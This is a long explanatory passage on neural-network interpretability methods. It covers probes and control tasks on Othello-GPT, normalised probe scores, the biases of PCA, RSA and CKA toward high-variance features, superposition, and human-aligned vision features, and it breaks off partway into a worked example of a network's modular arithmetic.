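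They measure leakage as the gain in a classifier's average log-likelihood over the best guess that ignores the code. Log-likelihood is higher when the classifier gives more probability to the right answer. With two equally common answers, the best guess without the code has an average log-likelihood of −0.69. A classifier that is always certain and right scores 0, a leakage of 0.69. One that gives 75% probability to an answer that is right 75% of the time scores −0.56, a leakage of 0.13. This calculation doesn't use the accuracy of the concept predictions, so checking the coordinates against their own labels will not reveal a leak. The researcher has to test whether the coordinates can predict something they should not contain information about.

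## Reading the Othello board out of a network

Board games share an advantage with computer-drawn images, because anyone with the list of moves can work out the true state of every square. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and every trapped disc changes colour. If black holds C4 and white holds D4 and E4, a black disc on F4 turns both white discs black. A disc can change colour many times during a game, and the list of moves doesn't record these flips.

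Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on such lists. It is a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer represents each item in a sequence as a list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer, using the items before it. Othello-GPT has eight layers and uses 512 numbers per move. Its vocabulary is 60 moves, one for each square that starts empty. It learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves, and never received a board, the rules, or information about which squares are adjacent.

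The trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy's error rate was still only 0.02% on games it could not have seen.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict the state of each square (black, white or empty) from x, the 512 activations after a given layer. A linear probe computes softmax(Wx). It forms one weighted sum of the activations for each of the three states, and the softmax function turns the sums into probabilities. A nonlinear probe computes softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), which is a small neural network with one hidden layer. The researchers trained both kinds on 80% of the examples and tested them on the rest.

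At its best layer, the linear probe misclassified 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for a linear probe on a network with random weights. The nonlinear probe's error was as low as 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the standard objection that the probe, not the network, may have computed the board. The moves determine the board, so a flexible enough probe could recover the moves from the activations and apply the rules itself. The random network is evidence against the probe doing all of this computation. Its activations also carry some information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong. But the comparison can't show whether the probe did a smaller part of it.

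### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vector that ELMo, a language model, produces for that word in its sentence. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Nothing about English predicts these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

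| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe's advantage of a tenth of a point is poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly, because that probe could memorise nearly the whole vocabulary. Shrinking the probe made it more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's neurons during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it didn't reliably make them more selective.

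Selectivity has problems too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one type of probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other experiments in the same paper suggested the opposite. Its explanation is that control tasks assume the representation contains no information about the random labels. But each label depends on the word, so a representation that makes words easy to identify also makes the labels easier to learn. Hewitt and Liang had seen signs of this. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second but much less selective, probably because the first layer makes the word easier to identify.

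A control task is most useful when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning lead to success when researchers insert them into another run. States from early steps succeed more often than states from late ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising the step. The control shuffles the labels among states from the same step, which removes any information beyond the step's success rate. All 50 main probes beat this control. For Llama 3.1 8B, they scored an average of 0.284 higher than the control, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

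### Mine and theirs instead of black and white

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same Othello-GPT with different labels. They called each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" (later work often says "theirs") if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly at its best layer. With black, white and empty as labels, nonlinear probes reached 98.7%, but linear probes reached only 75.0%.

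A small calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Suppose the network stores m, which is 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and p, which is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then the product mp, with 1 for black and −1 for white:

| p (player to move) | m (owner) | mp (colour) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (black) | 1 (mine) | 1 (black) |
| 1 (black) | −1 (theirs) | −1 (white) |
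| −1 (white) | 1 (mine) | −1 (white) |
| −1 (white) | −1 (theirs) | 1 (black) |

A linear probe can only compute a score of the form am + bp + k. The scores for the two black rows add up to 2k, and so do the scores for the two white rows, so the black rows cannot both score higher than the white ones. A nonlinear probe can compute mp with just two hidden neurons, because mp = ReLU(m + p) + ReLU(−m − p) − 1. For the second row, this gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

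This account also fits the linear probe's 75% accuracy. About 46% of squares are empty in a typical position. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would be right about half the time on the remaining 54%, for a total accuracy of 46% + 27% = 73%.

So the objection to flexible probes was partly right. The nonlinear probe could reach its high score by reading whether each disc belonged to the player about to move and then computing the colour itself. Othello-GPT did represent the board, but the representation seemed nonlinear because the researchers had chosen colour as the variable. In the earlier table of mismatches, this is a recoding, and the simplest repair was to change the labels.

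"Mine" and "theirs" are arguably more natural variables for this task than black and white. The rules are the same for both players, so whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it. A network that stored black and white would need either two versions of every rule or an extra step to convert colours into owners. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads, which carry information between positions in a transformer's input, attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. These heads switch between odd and even moves as the turn changes.

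The state "empty" is simpler. A square stays occupied once someone has played on it, so Othello-GPT only has to copy information about which moves have occurred. A probe for empty versus occupied squares was 76.8% accurate before the first layer's attention heads and 98.9% accurate just after them.

Nanda and colleagues took the result as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. One researcher could call this a nonlinear representation of distance. Another could call it a linear representation of squared distance, which is the natural variable because it appears in Newton's law of gravity.

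Hazineh and Zhang trained versions of Othello-GPT with different numbers of layers and found linearly encoded information about the board even in a network with one layer and one attention head.

### Editing the board

Probes alone can't show whether Othello-GPT uses the board to predict moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites a philosophical criterion under which a feature represents something only if it plays a causal role in the network's behaviour and helps explain its success.

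Li and colleagues tested this by changing the state of one square inside the network. They ran Othello-GPT on a partial game, stopped at a middle layer, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe reported the board they wanted:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the probe's error relative to the desired board, and α is the step size. They repeated the edit in each later layer because those layers also use unedited activations from earlier moves and partly undo an edit made at only one layer.

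To score an edit, the researchers compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves, counting both the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. Measured against the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. In a second set of 1,000 cases, the edited board could not arise in any legal game, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised the right moves for those boards, so it must have applied something like the rules to the edited squares.

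With the mine/yours labels, Nanda and colleagues needed only to add a fixed vector at each layer to change a disc from the opponent's to the player's own. The vector was the "mine" direction for that square, scaled by a constant.

| Edit | Errors with no edit | Errors after adjusting through the nonlinear probe | Errors after adding the linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
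| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

This is strong evidence that the network uses the board. The directions came from probes trained only to identify squares, but they still changed the network's move predictions in the way the rules require.

The network may not use the full board for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the network's most probable moves were exactly the legal ones. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the full board, and more often toward the end of the game. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Editing the board representation still worked at this stage, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may have several mechanisms for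 the same prediction, including one that uses the board.

They also found that linear probes could identify which discs the latest move had flipped, a variable that people would not need to describe a position and that probing only for the 64 squares would have missed. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one such disc reduced the errors relative to the unflipped board from 1.69 to 0.49.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

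An accuracy of 75% sounds like partial knowledge of the board, but how impressive it is depends on how well a probe could do without the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is how well simple inputs, chosen in advance, already predict the variable. The ceiling is how well the full input can predict it. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's normalised score is

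U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For a numerical variable T, the scores are R² values. If O stands for the simple inputs and I for the full input, the floor is 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T), the share of T's variance that O can explain, and the ceiling is the same expression with I in place of O. For categories such as the state of a square, Garg uses accuracy. A U of 1 means the probe predicts T as well as the full input allows, and a U of 0 means it does no better than the simple inputs allow. U can also be negative, because the activations may have lost information that the simple inputs contain.

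For Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1, since the moves determine the board. Garg's main floor predicts the board from who played on each square and how long ago, without simulating any flips. Its accuracy is about 0.80, so a probe has to account for flips to do much better.

| Probe | Floor | Score | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
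| Linear, mine/theirs/empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

For the first row, U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. The probe's 74% accuracy is worse than the 80% achievable by remembering who played where. With the other labels, a linear probe on the same network recovers 92% of the headroom, so a negative U is evidence only about one combination of probe and labels and can't show that the board is missing from the network. The nonlinear score is lower than Li and colleagues' because Garg trained the probes on fewer positions.

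The exact value of −0.30 shouldn't be given much weight, because it depends on how the floor is computed. Garg's floor comes from gradient boosting, a flexible method, while the probe is linear. With a linear floor of 0.76, U is −0.07. The choice of inputs matters even more. If the floor uses only the square's position and the move number, it drops to 0.62, and the same probe appears to recover 33% of the headroom. A floor that included a rough guess about flips would be higher than 0.80. The comparison between the two sets of labels still holds with a linear floor. In a separate test with linear probes throughout, adding the network's activations to the move information improved accuracy by 0.18 for mine/theirs but not at all for black/white.

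The ceiling matters when the data change, because a lower R² may reflect less available information rather than a worse representation. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies into one estimate, which requires inferring how much the true effects differ between studies. One probe target was the total weight the studies deserve after accounting for this variation. When Garg moved the largest network to data with noisier studies, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. U went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the network was still extracting about the same share of the available information.

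### Four other claims on the same scale

Garg also recalculated published results about what larger models represent. For the language models, Garg computes the floor from the text alone, by counting short sequences of letters or words. The ceiling is unknown in these cases, so Garg sets it to 1, which can only lower a positive U. A better text-based method could raise the floor, which would also lower U.

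| Variable | Floor | Probe score | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide (Llama-2) | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.70–0.77 |
| Coordinates of places in the US (Llama-2) | 0.46 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City (Llama-2) | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 | −0.17–0.04 |
| Truth, tested on a new type of statement (Llama-2) | 0.49–0.50 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.92–0.98 |
| User's age, gender, education or status (Llama-2-Chat) | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | too little headroom |
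| Gene variability, 10,000-cell data set (scGPT) | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Gene variability, 20,000-cell data set (scGPT) | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The claim that Llama-2 represents place coordinates holds at the scale of the world and the US. The floor, set by a method that uses only spelling, is as high as 0.61 because place names often contain clues such as the name of a state. The probes still close most of the gap between that floor and a perfect score. In New York City, they do no better than the spelling of the names, which often include boroughs and street numbers. These scores don't support the original suggestion that larger models might form a map of the city.

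Support for the claim about truth depends on the test. The wording alone predicts whether statements of the form "x is larger than y" are true with 99% accuracy, so a probe trained and tested on them provides almost no evidence for the claim. It is better to test the probe on a different kind of statement. Probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified 97% of Spanish–English translations correctly, although the wording patterns in the number statements were no help there. However, when probes on two sizes of Llama-2 were trained only on "larger than" statements, their accuracies on "smaller than" statements were 7% and 55%. The 7% result means that the first probe had learned something that reverses between the two sets. The claim holds up for probes trained on such opposites, but training on a single type of statement gives much weaker evidence for a truth direction.

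The published scores provide very little evidence that Llama-2-Chat represents **user attributes**. Language models wrote the conversations while playing users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and the wording reveals these attributes. Each of the main probes scored within the margin of error of the text-based baseline. Llama-2-Chat may still represent the attributes, but showing this would require conversations that reveal them less plainly.

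**scGPT** is a model trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. These measurements vary partly because cells really differ and partly because the equipment counts only a sample of each cell's molecules. Garg found that scGPT's activations contain some, but not all, of the information about the real variability that the number of molecules counted can't predict. The two data sets in the table have similar values of U despite very different raw scores, 0.81 and 0.57. On a breast tissue data set, U was only 0.28.

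### Rules in individual neurons

The squares of the Othello board correspond to directions in the 512 numbers that pass from layer to layer. Each layer also contains 2,048 neurons with an activation function. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to interpret these neurons individually in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* by fitting a decision tree to each one. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, such as whether D1 holds an opponent's piece or whether the last move flipped E2.

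The trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Many of these neurons respond to patterns that make a move legal. For example, one might be active when a square is empty, the next square on the diagonal is theirs, and the one after that is mine. So the variables that match individual neurons here are combinations of squares that matter for a rule. This fits the earlier observation that features tend to line up with neurons where an activation function acts on each neuron separately.

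Singh and colleagues checked the rules by setting the relevant neurons to zero. A move's probability dropped by an average of 0.057 when the matching pattern made the move legal, and by 0.031 when a different pattern did. The contrast was clearer away from the centre of the board, where the probability fell to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the matching pattern and 0.76% of positions with a different one. The neurons contribute to the rules that the trees describe, but in most positions the network could still predict the move without them. The trees can't describe a rule that needs more than four questions, and more than half the neurons in the layer fell short of the 70% threshold.

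### Do 64 probes share one structure?

Linear probes for the 64 squares, each with three possible states, give 192 directions. This list doesn't show how the direction for "C4 is mine" relates to the one for "D4 is mine", or how C4 relates to its neighbours. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) asked whether the directions are built from shared parts.

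Their probe learns a vector r_s for each square and a vector f_c for each state (mine, theirs or empty). It also learns a linear map that turns the network's activations into a small table of numbers, B. The score for square s being in state c is

r_sᵀ B f_c

The probe has one vector for each of the 64 squares, shared across all three states, and one vector for each state, shared across all squares. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, it identified 99% of squares correctly using 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to about the same number of parameters with truncated singular value decomposition reduced their accuracy to 85%. Edits based on the shared vectors also changed the predicted moves with almost no errors, even when they altered several squares at once.

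High accuracy does not show that the shared structure comes from the network, though. Lee and colleagues replaced Othello-GPT's activations with an artificial code. They assigned a random vector to each combination of square and state, then represented each position as the sum of its 64 vectors. The same type of probe also reached 99% accuracy on this code, which had no such structure.

The square vectors provide better evidence. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to its neighbours on the board, a much higher share than with the random code. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for the random code and 3% when the probe was trained on boards with randomly chosen colours. Othello-GPT's activations therefore reflect the layout of a board that the network was never given,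 and separate probes for each square would not have revealed this. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself stores squares and states separately or multiplies them together, because they did not study how it computes the board.

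## Comparing networks that compute several features at once

A probe can test for a variable that researchers have already thought of, such as the owner of a disc on C4. When they don't know which variables to look for, they often summarise a whole layer instead. They plot its activations along the directions of greatest variation, or measure how closely the similarities between its responses to different inputs match those in another network or a brain. Both methods treat the features that cause most of the variation as the ones that matter most to the computation.

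Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, 2024) tested this assumption by training networks to output several known features of each input separately. The features were statistically independent and each determined exactly one output, so they all had the same role once the network had computed them.

### Equal roles, unequal strength

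The simplest network was a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of layers, which received lists of zeros and ones. It had to report an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd:

easy = A, hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The remaining inputs were noise. After training, the network reported both features perfectly on new inputs.

To measure how strongly a layer represents a feature f, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activations from the feature, which is the reverse of what a probe does. Let h(x) be the layer's activations for input x, minus their average, and let ĥ(x) be the best linear prediction of them from f(x) alone. The share of variance that the feature explains is

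R² = 1 − E|h(x) − ĥ(x)|² / E|h(x)|²

In a follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard feature about 5%. The variance due to the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

The network used the weak feature. The researchers took the difference between the predicted activations with a feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference while the network ran. This flipped the network's answer for that feature on every test input and didn't affect the other answer, unless the change was extremely large. Flipping the hard feature took a smaller change because its two values lie closer together in the layer.

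### Difficulty, order, frequency and position

Part of the gap arises because networks learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature alone and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

The rest has to do with the number of ways to compute a hard feature. To compute whether exactly one of X and Y is 1, a network can combine "X or Y" with "not both", or combine "X but not Y" with "Y but not X". These routes produce different activations, and some of the variation in them helps compute the feature without tracking its value. The researchers therefore also predicted the activations from the full pattern of relevant inputs (four inputs have 16 possible patterns). The gap on this measure was still large when the network was trained on the features simultaneously. It disappeared, and in some cases slightly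 reversed, only when the network had learned the hard feature first.

Features present in 10% of the inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network computed all of them perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features receive more training updates and so develop earlier. But some of the difference follows from the definition of variance. A two-valued feature that is on with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for p = 0.5 and 0.09 for p = 0.1. Even if both features moved the activations equally far, the rare one would account for only 36% as much variance.

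To test the effect of position, the researchers trained 128 transformers, each with an encoder that read a string of letters and a decoder that reported eight features of the string one after another. The order of the features varied between networks. Just before the output, features explained roughly 40% to 70% of the variance, and features reported earlier generally explained more. These shares are high because the researchers measured each feature at the step where the decoder reported it. In the encoder's last layer, no feature explained more than about 2%, and position made little difference.

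The bias doesn't always favour easy features. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape. Ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. ResNets, in which information can skip layers, represented shape most strongly, even though they also learned colour first and shape last. When each image contained three objects and each question had two possible answers, ResNets instead represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. In the perceptrons, one combination of training settings produced a slight bias toward the hard feature. A researcher therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that weakly represented features are always the difficult ones.

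### Three ways to summarise a layer

Let H be a table with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each neuron, after subtracting every neuron's average.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most. The first principal component is the direction v, of length 1, that maximises the variance

vᵀCv, where C = HᵀH/n

Each later component is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to all the earlier components. If λ_k is the variance along component k, its share of the total variance is λ_k / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …). Researchers often plot the first two components and ignore the rest.

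Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems whose neurons do not correspond, such as a network and a brain. For each system, the researcher computes the distance D_ij = |h_i − h_j| between the activations for every pair of inputs. The score is the correlation between the two sets of distances:

RSA = corr(D_ij in system A, D_ij in system B), over all pairs i < j

The similarity score is high when inputs that are far apart in one system are also far apart in the other. Other versions of the score use different measures of distance or correlation.

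Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from dot products instead of distances. Let K = H_A H_Aᵀ, so that K_ij is the dot product of system A's activations for inputs i and j, and let L be the same table for system B. Then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the score, which runs from 0 to 1, as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) points out that reordering the neurons, rotating the representation or multiplying all activations by the same number doesn't change the score. Other kernels can replace the dot product, but almost everyone uses this linear version, according to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).

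CKA scores also depend on how much data the researcher has. Gröger and colleagues note that the usual estimate can be too high for small samples. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that a popular correction can give arbitrarily low scores for perfectly matching representations when a researcher samples both few inputs and few neurons, as is normal in brain recordings.

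### Two features with variances 9 and 1

Unequal variances distort all three methods even with unlimited data. Suppose a and b are independent features, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the last hidden layer of network A has two neurons with activations 3a and b, whose variances are 9 and 1. The output layer multiplies the first neuron by 1/3 and the second by 1, so it outputs both features exactly and at the same scale.

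The first principal component is the first neuron, which accounts for 9/(9 + 1) = 90% of the variance. A plot along that component shows two clusters, one for each value of a, and does not show b.

CKA gives a even more weight. When independent features lie along separate directions, with variances s_k in one network and t_k in the other, the formula reduces to

CKA = Σ s_k t_k / √(Σ s_k² × Σ t_k²)

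Comparing network A with a network that computes only feature a gives 9/√(81 + 1) = 0.99, and comparing it with one that computes only feature b gives 1/√82 = 0.11. The table adds two more comparisons and gives RSA scores for a large set of inputs in which every combination of features is equally common.

| Network compared with A | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Computes only a | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Computes only b | 0.11 | 0.22 |
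| Computes a and an unrelated feature c, with variances 9 and 1 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Computes a and b, with variances 1 and 9 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

The third network looks almost identical to A but doesn't compute b. The fourth computes the same two features as A. It looks very different, but multiplying one neuron by 3 and dividing the other by 3 would make the two networks the same.

Trained networks behave the same way. In the follow-up study by Lampinen and colleagues, networks that output both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks that output only the easy one, and very different from networks that output only the hard one. In the original experiments, two networks that each computed two odd-or-even features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. The first few components from PCA also missed the hard feature. One network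 still output the easy feature perfectly when Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two components of its last hidden layer, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

Regression, which predicts one network's activations from another's, is also an unreliable way to compare networks. Braun and colleagues let the weights of linear networks drift at random among perfect solutions to a task. How well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on how much task-irrelevant information each kept, and only slightly on whether the two computed the same function.

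When researchers compare networks with brains, they often treat the accuracy with which one person's brain activity predicts another's as the best score a network could be expected to reach. But if two brains compute a difficult feature in incompatible ways, neither brain's activity predicts the other's for that feature, so a network could reach that score without computing the feature.

### Why rescaling does not solve the problem

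One remedy is to give every direction the same variance before comparing, which raises the CKA between network A and the fourth network in the table from 0.22 to 1. But this also amplifies noise. The perceptron's last hidden layer had 64 neurons and needed only two directions for its two answers. If the other 62 directions varied independently between two such networks, equalising all the variances would give a CKA of 2/64, or 0.03, even though the networks compute the same thing.

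Interventions are better evidence, but researchers have to choose what to intervene on, often using PCA, regression or similar tools. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong intervention on one feature can override another that normally contributes to the same output, so the second appears irrelevant. They recommend starting from a full description of what the system does and looking for behaviour that the known features don't explain. This is simple for the perceptron, because a researcher who has found only the easy feature can see that half the outputs remain unexplained. It is harder for a brain or a language model, which has no such short list of outputs.

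### How superposition lowers similarity scores

Two networks can also look different because they pack the same features into their neurons in different ways. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, examined how superposition affects scores based on mapping one network onto another. One such score pairs the neurons of two networks, much as the MCC pairs coordinates with factors. Suppose a neuron in one network carries a single feature f₁, and its partner carries an equal mixture of three independent features with the same variance, (f₁ + f₂ + f₃)/√3. Their correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58, and for a mixture of n such features it is 1/√n.

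Longon and colleagues trained small networks to compress 64 features, each active 10% of the time, into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Networks that started from different random weights arranged their shared features differently. For almost every neuron, the best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network to separate the features and compared those instead of the neurons. The similarity scores rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but fell for those with 8, possibly because the two networks had few features in common.

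The results for large image networks were similar but less consistent. Separating the features raised the score between two vision transformers at both layers tested. It also raised the score between two ResNets at a deep layer, but lowered it at an intermediate one.

Regression scores also improved, as long as the researchers applied a sparse autoencoder only to the network they were predicting from. The autoencoder can separate features that a linear map can't, and the regression can then combine those features to fit the target network's neurons. Applying sparse autoencoders to both networks usually lowered the scores, probably because their errors added up.

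Replacing a network's neurons with separated features also improved predictions of human brain activity. Longon and colleagues used recordings from higher visual areas of people looking at photographs. For one person, predictions improved by 13.9% for a ResNet and 3.5% for a vision transformer, and three other people's data showed the same pattern.

These gains are consistent with superposition hiding a real similarity, but they don't measure how much it hides. Nobody knows the true features of these image networks, and Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the sparse autoencoders may have built new, more useful features instead of recovering the network's own. In the comparisons between networks, they used untrained autoencoders of the same size to check that extra dimensions alone did not explain the gains. Their mathematical argument covers pairing neurons, and they leave regression and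 RSA to future work.

Sparse autoencoders don't remove the variance problem either. They are trained to minimise the squared error of their reconstructions, and Lampinen and colleagues warn that this favours features with high variance. For an autoencoder trained on a layer like network A's, dropping b increases the error much less than dropping a.

### Training a network to agree with human similarity judgments

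Researchers also compare networks with people. They show someone three images, ask which is the odd one out, and check whether the distances between the network's representations of those images single out the same one. Many hope that training a network to agree with such judgments will make its features resemble human concepts. Similarity scores can't establish that resemblance, so researchers have to test each feature individually.

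In *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) compared DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels, with its successor DINOv3 and with a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had trained further on human similarity judgments. For each model, they extracted 7,680 features with a sparse autoencoder, then chose the three that contributed most to classifying each of 559 photographs.

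Participants saw an artificial image that strongly activated a feature, and nine photographs with heatmaps showing where the feature was active. They then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. The score depends on how active the feature was at that spot, with 50 for average activation, which counts as chance, and 100 for the maximum. The table gives the median score over the responses of 119 participants, along with the other measurements.

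| Model | Agreement with human judgments (%) | Interpretability score | Image classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8 | 71.2 | 84 |
| DINOv3 | 87.8 | 78.1 | 83.9 |
| DINOv2 trained on human judgments | 95.5 | 86.8 | 77 |

The extra training made DINOv2's features significantly easier to locate but lowered its classification accuracy by seven percentage points. The features also covered smaller regions of the image and looked less visually rich, so it is unclear whether agreement with people or the smaller regions made them easier to locate.

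*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, suggests that the regions matter. It tested six vision transformers with 377 participants, some of whom described features in words instead of clicking. Across the models, the clicking score had a correlation of 0.91 with how concentrated the features were in small regions, and of 0.84 with agreement on coarse similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. The correlations with agreement on fine similarities, such as those between two species of butterfly, were weak and not statistically significant.

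This seems to conflict with the DINOv2 experiment, which trained the model on fine judgments, but the six models differed too little in fine agreement to show much about the effect of a large increase. Colin, Oliver and Serre, in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, list scores between 83.5% and 87.8%, all far below the 95.5% that DINOv2 reached after extra training. The evidence for coarse agreement is also weak, since it comes from only six models, and on a second set of coarse judgments the correlation with the clicking score was 0.71 and not statistically significant.

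A more direct test would measure interpretability before and after training on coarse judgments. Such training can change a model substantially. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), it raised one large vision transformer's accuracy on coarse odd-one-out judgments from 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, to 69%.

People's impressions of features can't replace these tests. Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe features from six models and rate their confidence. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, but their descriptions of those features fit the images second worst of the six models, and they agreed with each other least about what the features were.

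## How a network does clock arithmetic

In some tasks, the variables people would think of first are the wrong ones to probe for. The best-studied example is modular addition, which is ordinary addition that starts again from zero at a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock the modulus is 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Most people would add 9 and 5 to get 14, then subtract 12, but small networks usually learn to add angles instead.

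### Delayed generalisation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Each number from 0 to 112 was a separate symbol, which the network converted into an embedding, a list of 128 learned values. Four attention heads and a layer of 512 ReLU neurons processed the embeddings, and an output layer gave a score to each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions.

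The network soon answered every training question correctly but failed on most of the others, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions climbed to nearly 100%. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported and named this kind of delayed generalisation. In the experiments modulo 113, grokking occurred only with some form of regularisation, such as weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training.

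### Adding angles

On a 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock. Adding angles makes it unnecessary to subtract 12, because a full turn returns to the same place.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. For a number a and modulus P, these are cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/P. The whole number k is the frequency, meaning how many times the numbers from 0 to P wind around the circle. With k = 1 on the 12-hour clock, the calculation has three steps:

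1. Look up both inputs. For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5, they are −0.87 and 0.5.
2. Combine them with the identities cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). This gives a cosine of 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 + 0 = 0.87, which is the point at 60°.
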